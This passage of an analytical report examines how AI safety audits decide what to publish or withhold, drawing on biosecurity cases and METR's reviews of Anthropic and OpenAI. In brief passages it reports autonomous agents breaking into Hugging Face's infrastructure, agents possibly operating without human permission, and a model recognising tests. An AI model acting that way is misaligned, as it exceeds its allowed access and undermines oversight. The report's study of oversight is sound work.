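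Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether scientists should have released something draws attention to it. They therefore want researchers to judge the danger before doing the work. Evaluators could do this by agreeing before a test what they would leave out of the report.

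Lewis and colleagues judge how hazardous information is by how much it adds to what is already widely available. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle whose hardest-to-find pieces are the most hazardous. Information is also more dangerous if it makes up for something the attacker lacks. An AI model that answers questions like an experienced virologist might do that for an amateur, although nobody learns laboratory skills entirely from text. When the danger is uncertain, they usually recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard is worse than overestimating it.

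The case for withholding also depends on how many attackers are likely and how skilled they are. A few highly skilled attackers probably already know any finding that is easy to rediscover, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. But many unskilled attackers may not know it, and publishing it can remove an obstacle for them. Much of the concern about AI and weapons is about amateurs, which favours withholding.

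A 2001 experiment shows how hard it can be to judge whether to publish a hazardous finding. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary form. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the finding suggested that someone could make smallpox that would defeat the vaccine. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Critics thought the paper could only do harm, while others thought it helped by prompting work on drugs to back up the vaccine. Lewis and colleagues don't settle the question, but they think the case for disclosure has to be stronger when the worst outcome is a catastrophe for civilisation.

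### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread reliably from person to person. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*.

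American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, to review both papers. The board had no legal power to stop or change them, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing them in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the journals to print the conclusions without the data needed to repeat the experiments. Governments would still have learned that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which nobody had been sure of before.

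The journals' editors were willing to consider this only if flu researchers and public health officials around the world could get the full details some other way. The US government started looking for a secure way to share them but hadn't found one by March 2012, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

Part of the difficulty was legal. A 1985 presidential directive recognised only open publication and classification, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. Classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting. Redaction would have triggered export control laws that made it impossible to share the missing data, as CTV News explained in *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, so even the people with the best reason to see the data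 could not have received it. No agency wanted the job of passing it on either, according to Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*.

In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization led to a letter from 22 scientists and public health officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

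NSABB's official explanation, in *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), is mostly about evidence. The majority now thought the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, partly because the viruses didn't appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for them in nature, and worried that other countries would resent the United States for withholding useful information. Berns agreed that the research had come to look less dangerous, but said the failure to make redaction work was also a factor. Another member said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction, according to CTV News. Because the research came to look less dangerous at the same time as redaction proved unworkable, it is hard to tell whether the board would have changed its mind on the science alone.

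The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper still gave enough information for near-term misuse. They also doubted the benefits, because laboratory mutations might not match those that arise in nature and the existing surveillance system couldn't have spotted a dangerous strain before it spread. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, board member Michael Osterholm complained that the board had only "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

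Redaction failed in the bird flu case largely because the people who needed the details were scattered across the world's laboratories and health ministries. An evaluator who finds a jailbreak is better placed, because the developer needs the details most and the evaluator is already talking to it. A finding about what a model knows is closer to the bird flu case, since it might matter to health agencies, companies that sell synthetic DNA and rival developers. A channel for sharing details with all of them would have to exist before the finding was made, and biologists were still asking for a channel of this kind in their own field years later. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends secure platforms with different levels of access, and agreed criteria for redaction.

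In November 2012 the board drew up four tests for deciding whether H5N1 research should be published in the ordinary way. It asked whether the research created a virus that could do substantial harm, whether the harm could come soon, whether countermeasures were lacking or inadequate, and whether someone could misuse the results with little further information and readily available skills. A paper needn't meet all four, since one very serious risk could decide the matter. The board admitted that the answers depend on informed but subjective judgements. The tests apply quite well to AI. A jailbreak no longer meets the third test once the developer has blocked it. Clear instructions for an amateur may meet all four.

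### What developers leave out

Developers report their tests for biological and chemical risk mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for these firms, described its members' thinking on what to disclose in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The paper divides information into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see and what firms should keep private. The forum's stated reason for the limits is that reports on how AI might help create biological threats could increase the risk that the tests are meant to measure. The forum also publishes its own material on AI and biology only after experts in the field have reviewed it, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream*. Its list of issue briefs up to the end of July 2026 includes no revised version of the tiers.

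Under the forum's approach, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will create no information or attention hazard. The biosecurity board instead supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. Compared with the board's rule, the forum's shifts the burden of proof from those who want secrecy to those who want to publish. Lewis and colleagues' advice to be cautious when unsure gives the forum's approach some support. But the findings are about the models of the forum's own members, so a rule that withholds findings when there is doubt is also convenient for them.

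In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, looked at what eight developers had published. The table gives their results. A benchmark here is a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark.

| Developer and model | Biological risk tests reported | Share that were benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
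| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | About 40% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | About 80% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | About 50% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Said it had tested, with almost no detail | Unknown |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None found | None found |

Benchmarks were the most open part of these reports, because researchers had usually published a paper describing them, with some example questions. One benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about problems in complex laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. These scores are a serious warning, but they wouldn't help anyone carry out an experiment.

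The other tests were much harder to judge. OpenAI used unpublished questions on practical laboratory knowledge. Anthropic tested how much its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, but didn't publish the rubric for grading their answers. Developers often didn't explain how hard the testers had tried to draw out a model's abilities, or who had carried out the attacks on its safeguards. Government evaluators also withheld details, as when the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five models in May 2024 without naming them.

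The review dates from June 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since, but it still shows how widely reporting varied among firms that faced much the same hazards. Anthropic went from a few paragraphs on biological risk for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4 about 15 months later. OpenAI's section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than those for its previous releases. If firms left out details only because they were dangerous, it would be hard to explain why one wrote ten pages and four others wrote nothing.

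### Information that is already public

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes some critics' objection that these tests mostly measure how well a model repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. If the critics are right, a transcript of the model's answers contains little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

People who favour secrecy reply that public information can still be hard to find, connect or recognise as important. Esvelt's example is the laboratory assembly of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Specialists already knew this was possible, because other scientists had assembled far larger genomes. Most people would not have made the connection, but news coverage of the horsepox work explained it. Esvelt thinks every further link or citation makes matters a little worse, and he deliberately left the references out of his own paragraph on public hazards.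 Researchers can also excuse publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Because everyone could use this excuse, Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

Taken too far, the worry about attention would rule out almost any discussion of risk, including Bostrom's paper, and Bostrom hopes that studying dangers reduces them on the whole. The worry is also weaker when the danger is obvious. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological weapons. An evaluator who later makes the same general point about a similar model tells attackers little, but a list of the tasks where the model helped most would still give them new information.

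The argument from public information also makes it harder for developers to justify withholding transcripts. If a model's answers are no better than a web search, its transcripts are mostly harmless, and a firm that calls those answers too dangerous to release implies that the model offers something a web search doesn't. The firm could still have another reason to withhold the transcripts, since the test questions may be hazardous even when the answers are poor.

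### Defenders who need the details

Withholding information can also stop people from protecting themselves, or from finding out that there is no danger. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked the journal to publish their papers without the genetic sequence, and it agreed because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited the number of laboratories that could develop one. Although the scientists had acted responsibly, withholding the sequence made it harder for others to check their claims. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

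Lewis and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the form of disclosure that gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. Their suggestions include checking who is asking for the information and not drawing attention to possible misuse. In the toxin case, they think wider disclosure would probably have been better, since the worst likely outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe.

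How much defenders gain also depends on whether they can use knowledge of an attack to protect against it. A model's developer can use a jailbreak to improve its safeguards, and other developers can check whether it works on their models. Few people outside those companies can use the prompt for defence, though independent researchers may spot a pattern that the companies have missed. A transcript of weapons advice is less useful for defence. A health agency would want to know which threats have become easier to carry out, and could prepare for many of them without the instructions.

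### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Ho and Berg found that, without the withheld details, they could do little more than trust the results developers reported. Firms have a reason to test too little or understate risk, because finding a dangerous ability means extra safeguards and delay.

In Anthropic's trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on average. The company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that level, or 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether a score above 100% was possible, because the system card didn't give the range. If it wasn't, no result could have crossed the threshold on a simple reading. Publishing the range would not help a terrorist. Ho and Berg accept that firms may have good reasons to hide the marking scheme itself, but they think hazard is unlikely to explain all the omissions. They also note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind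 and Meta set no clear threshold for any individual test. Anthropic's threshold could be questioned partly because the company had published more.

One answer is to let trusted outsiders do the checking. Ho and Berg would place more trust in tests by bodies such as the UK institute, SecureBio and RAND, though these groups tested less often and might not get access before a model's release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that public details also help, because a wider pool of reviewers can find mistakes in methods that are still new. It also notes that testing before release sometimes happens under significant time pressure.

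Outsiders don't need equally strong evidence for every claim. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in switching on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, even though they couldn't check much of its evidence. A firm that announces a danger takes on burdens, so it has little reason to invent one, though it may like to advertise how powerful its model is. Readers have more reason to ask for proof when a firm announces low risk, because it then gets to release its model with fewer restrictions.

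### Which parts of a finding the argument covers

The argument for secrecy is strongest for an audit's working material and the detailed steps of an attack. A jailbreak prompt may need to stay secret even after the developer has fixed the flaw, if the same prompt works on other models.

An overall verdict or score is too general to guide anyone's work, but a breakdown by pathogen or by stage of weapon-making creates an attention hazard. Evaluators therefore have a fair reason to send the breakdown only to people who can act on it.

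The argument for withholding hazardous findings doesn't apply to facts about the auditors' methods, such as the range of possible scores and the result that would have counted as dangerous.

The case for withholding is weakest when an audit finds low risk. If testers tried hard and the model gave them only vague or wrong advice, the transcript is unlikely to help an attacker, provided the evaluator removes any questions that are dangerous in themselves.

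## The case for publishing the verdict and withholding the evidence

A third position tries to satisfy both sides by letting an independent expert see everything, including the developer's trade secrets and the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and giving the public a conclusion it can rely on. Financial audits work roughly this way. An accounting firm examines a company's ledgers and invoices and publishes an opinion on whether the accounts are fair, and shareholders act on that opinion without seeing those records.

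The public would learn which firm was audited, what the auditor concluded and perhaps the score. Only the auditor and the developer would have the working material and the dangerous parts of the method. Reporters and customers could still pressure the named firm, and an attacker would learn little.

Publishing a verdict without the evidence is harder for AI audits than for financial ones. Accountants check a company's books against rules that many companies share, and the accounts are public. Evaluators of AI models still disagree about what to measure, so readers learn less from a short opinion by one of them.

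### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed version of this position. They want third parties with deep but secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards.

One argument is that companies can't earn justified trust just by publishing more. Many important details are legitimately confidential, and it often takes an expert to interpret the rest. Companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical. Published information also rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or omitted a bad result.

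An auditor who has read the test logs can see how hard the testers tried and whether they reported only the favourable results, and say so without publishing any dangerous tasks.

The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because an auditor who tests one model in isolation could assess it correctly and still misjudge the risk if, for example, staff were running a version without the safeguards.

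A company may not want outsiders to see so much, but Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. For the most sensitive material, they suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on company premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors may not see. A summary keeps the material secret, but the auditors have to trust the AI system to summarise it accurately.

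### Four levels of assurance

Readers who can't see the evidence need to know how much of it the auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What the auditor can vouch for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of practice in January 2026, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
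| AAL-2 | The company's risks more broadly, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, and that the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

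The levels describe confidence in the audit, not the safety of the model. If a developer got a favourable report at AAL-1 and a damning one at AAL-2, the damning one would deserve more weight.

Auditors can rule out significant deception only at AAL-4, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. For now, a published verdict is reliable only if the company told the truth about whatever the auditor couldn't check. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the research that would make the two higher levels possible.

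Verdicts also go out of date, sometimes within days, as developers change their models and the software around them. Auditors would therefore state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding would lapse if they changed. Between full audits, a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest.

### What the public gets to read

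Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and auditor's recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would read the full report. Everyone else, probably including most of the customers and investors who might act on the verdict, would get a summary or a redacted version.

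The phrase "a summary or a redacted version" is vague. Charnock and colleagues describe four more precise degrees of disclosure for embedded assessments.

| What the public gets | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The firm has least to fear from letting evaluators in, and its staff can speak freely | Nobody outside can ask about the findings or even knows they exist |
| A statement that a review took place | Reporters and legislators can ask what came of it | People may take the firm's participation as a sign that it passed |
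| A summary | The public can compare the verdict with the firm's own claims | Readers can't tell how well the evidence supports the verdict |
| A detailed report | Other experts can check the reasoning and find mistakes | The report takes the most work to clear and contains the most that could help attackers or rivals |

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least once a quarter. Evaluators would explain what they examined, what they found, the evidence for it, what they were unsure about, and which earlier recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The researchers accept that some evidence must stay private, but they would publish much more than a verdict.

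The developer would see each report before publication and would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep the final say over what the report contains, so the developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers, in a published statement, whether anything removed matters to the conclusions.

Readers of a summary can't easily tell whether a fault has been fixed, so Charnock and colleagues also propose rules for what happens after publication. The developer would make a senior employee formally accountable for its response, publish a plan listing the recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. As embedded assessments mature, evaluators would also escalate the worst cases beyond the board to a government body if the company's own governance had failed to deal with them.

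### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Among evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has come closest to working this way. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them using material the public cannot see.

The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that later lead to disaster. Anthropic shared drafts with METR, both with and without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's evaluators could read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although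 it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make Anthropic's results less reliable.

#### The February 2026 report

METR's next review was more critical. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, including AI research, because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of its ability to work independently, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

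METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows what an evaluator can do with private material. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR found several faults in the survey:

- On the most important question, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 people had ticked that box, they could have meant anything from 0% to nearly 50%.
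- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- Five people initially gave some other answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

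METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affected their work, since its own trials with programmers had shown how hard this is to estimate.

METR also objected to the argument itself, because a model that can't fully automate research could still be dangerous. Progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction.

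METR agreed with the section's conclusion but said publicly that the section did not adequately support it. METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable of such research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole scientific field. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

A simple pass or fail would have hidden the difference between a true conclusion and a well-supported one. METR could explain the difference because the wording of a staff survey doesn't help anyone build a weapon or train a rival model. Readers could judge the criticism, and much of the outside evidence was public too. METR also compared Anthropic's published summaries of the survey and the monitoring with the private material, which outsiders couldn't do, and reported that they were generally consistent.

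#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic received a list of METR's disagreements on 25 March 2026 and a draft review on 14 April. METR then wrote two versions of the review, one about the report as written and one that allowed for the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. It expected Anthropic to say that one respondent had never directly answered the key question, and to specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model.

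These corrections made the report more accurate but left the argument largely unchanged. Both versions of the review include METR's complaints about the answer scale, the framing of the survey and the missing case of partial automation.

By August 2026 Anthropic had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research, according to the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), and was publishing an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work. This addresses part of METR's objection about partial automation, though Anthropic may have made the change for its own reasons.

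#### The reviews of the August report

METR published two reviews of the August report, and they differ greatly in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The review covered the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had just raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

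The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. It was part of a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic provided the private version of its report and a large amount of other internal data. Without assurance levels, a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the August report would not know that one section had received far more scrutiny than the other.

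In the November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public and private versions of the report differed on this. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

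METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from the public version alone. METR's finding is the best evidence so far that an evaluator with private access can correct what a developer tells the public, even if the evaluator can't publish everything it saw.

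The same investigation produced a broader report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, one benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

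Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate is weak evidence because it came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that staff judge such effects badly. The benchmark scores are better evidence, but ETV Bharat reports that METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks.

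Readers could check much less of the November assessment than of the May review. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

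In May, METR published its reasons along with its verdict, so sceptics could argue with them. In November, a sceptic who doubted that AI had caused most of the acceleration couldn't see much of the analysis behind that claim. METR also acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous, and expert readers are most useful when reasonable people could interpret the same data differently.

Both reviews also lagged behind Anthropic's newest models. The May review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. The November review covered models from mid-July, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models since then. Even the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues propose might not keep up. The broader assessment was more current, but it covered the pace of progress, not the overall danger of the newest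 models.

### Trusting an auditor whom the firm admitted

One objection is that the public must trust an auditor whom the firm chose and gave access. If readers can't check the evidence, they can't be more confident in the verdict than they are in the auditor.

METR's case shows that refusing money doesn't remove the problem. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them for its research. It can afford to lose a developer's goodwill financially, since METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. But it still needs a company's permission to work inside it. ETV Bharat describes Anthropic as having invited METR in, and Amodei had singled METR out as a suitable evaluator when he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

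An evaluator may therefore soften a criticism for fear of not being asked back, even if no one threatens it. There is no sign that METR did so. It criticised Anthropic's argument in May, got far more access later in the year, and then, shortly before a planned stock market flotation, reported that the company had understated its pace. But this record covers only reviews that took place, and outsiders can't count the evaluators whom developers never invited or the questions that nobody got to ask.

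Developers can also decide whether a review happens. When Anthropic published the August report, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review but hadn't used it, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company's own policy promised only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public external review, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

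A developer may fool even an honest and well-funded evaluator. After its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it often had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the process.

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by tier and speciality and hold them accountable for bad work. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new role. They also recommend paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

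These rules would help most with conflicts of interest that involve money or jobs. They would do less about the fear of losing access, unless standard terms also guaranteed that an evaluator could return. Waiting periods could also exclude many of the people who understand how frontier developers train their models, because they have worked for one. Charnock and colleagues address access more directly. They would have developers give evaluators any additional information they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. They also suggest involving several evaluation organisations where one lacks the expertise, which would make it harder for a single friendly evaluator to shape the overall assessment.

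The most ambitious proposal is an "auditor of auditors", which Brundage and colleagues model on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. It would be especially useful after an audit like the one in November. If its inspectors could read METR's full report of about 100 pages, they could tell the public whether the redacted evidence supported the verdict, without releasing the evidence.

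The public would still have to trust the overseer, which would need staff who understand the evidence and have no stake in the result. But a company would find it harder to influence two organisations than one, particularly if it had no say in choosing the second.

Some of the people behind these proposals work at METR and Apollo Research, two evaluators that would gain from more demand for audits. That isn't a reason to reject the proposals, several of which would place new burdens on evaluators, but governments should probably get advice on the accreditation rules from people who won't be applying for accreditation.

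### Where the three views part

Those who would publish the full findings and name the firms, those who would withhold hazardous findings, and those who would publish only the verdict disagree more about four practical questions than about principles.

Researchers and developers disagree about who should decide what to withhold from the public. In Gender Shades, the researchers decided for themselves what to publish. A developer that fears helping attackers wants to make that decision, or at least to have a veto. Supporters of publishing the verdict would let the developer redact only narrow categories of information and give the evaluator the final say.

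There is also disagreement about whether naming a firm is safe. Publishing a verdict that names a firm protects the public only if it doesn't show attackers which model to try. If it does, withholding the evidence doesn't make publication safe, and the auditor has to choose between leaving the firm anonymous and accepting the risk of naming it.

Whether private findings change what firms do is largely an empirical question. Raji and Buolamwini expected firms to act under outside pressure, whereas an evaluator who sends the details only to the developer and its board is relying on them to act without that pressure. METR sent its criticisms of the February report privately but was also about to publish them, so Anthropic's corrections don't show whether private findings are enough.

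METR saw Anthropic's private data because Anthropic agreed to show it. If the law gave evaluators a right of entry, or required developers to publish certain findings, developers would have less power to decide who audits them and what the public reads.

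## Who decides what is withheld in frontier audits

If developers withheld findings only because they were dangerous, published audits would omit jailbreak prompts, attack steps and weapons advice but include harmless facts. If developers were mainly protecting themselves, the audits would also omit embarrassing or commercially valuable information. Outsiders can't read the missing passages, but several evaluators who worked with AI companies in 2026 have described the terms they accepted. Readers can work out from those terms who could remove what, and sometimes why.

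Most of this work was about whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, and whether the developers would notice. Evaluators doing this work see a great deal of proprietary information and few recipes for weapons, so trade secrecy was bound to come up more often than in a test of biological knowledge. The engagements are better evidence of how much power developers have over a report than of how they would handle a finding that could get people killed.

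### METR's pilot with four companies

The frankest account comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It thought they plausibly could on a small scale, but lacked the means to make such an operation hard to shut down.

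Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement over earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain reports for approval.

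METR also said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, because any company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth left after seeing a draft of its private report. The right to leave silently also skews what the public learns about the industry, because companies with bad results have the most reason to use it.

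The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. According to the report's redaction statement, nothing important to the conclusions is missing apart from the cases it notes. But METR acknowledged that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it hadn't marked these cuts.

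The redaction statement helps readers who trust METR's judgement and want to know whether a company interfered with it. It is less useful to sceptics, who want to see the details supporting a conclusion, because METR let the companies remove those details without marking the removals.

METR was most unusual in describing how its own interests affected its work. It said it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, whereas Gender Shades had relied on comparing companies.

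Careful auditors drop weak and irrelevant claims, but in its account METR mentions dropping only unflattering ones. A report that holds criticism to a stricter standard than praise will be more favorable than the evidence supports, even if every sentence is true. METR still stood by its conclusions, and called for clearer standards on what evaluators and the public should get to see.

### Approval and redaction at OpenAI

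For its next evaluation, in June, METR tested a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a standard non-disclosure agreement, without the freedom it had gained in May. In a note on independence at the top of its post, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information.

METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, whose job is to protect the company's reputation and limit its liabilities. They are not well placed to judge whether a paragraph would help an attacker, which is a question for security or biology specialists. OpenAI may have consulted such specialists as well.

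In July, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, investigate. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

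A company that sets the length of an audit can limit what investigators find as effectively as one that redacts material. Mother Jones reports that the volume of material forced the three investigators to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back twice, and METR and Redwood praised the access it eventually provided.

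OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which METR and Redwood published in August. The two organisations also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. They also said that worry about deterring developers from calling in outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

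There is a reasonable argument for softening an audit report, because a harsh one could lead the next company to investigate its own incident alone, and the public would then know less. But softening benefits future readers while leaving readers of the current report less informed, and they can't tell by how much. A redaction statement doesn't help them, because it covers only information that someone removed, not a paragraph moved from the summary to page 40 or a criticism weakened in editing.

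METR lists the Hugging Face investigation on its website as a "Partnership", the same label it gives its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the pilot with four companies. The label is accurate, since none of this work could have happened without the companies' consent, though it would be an odd one for a regulator's accident investigation.

### The October report that the public saw in summary

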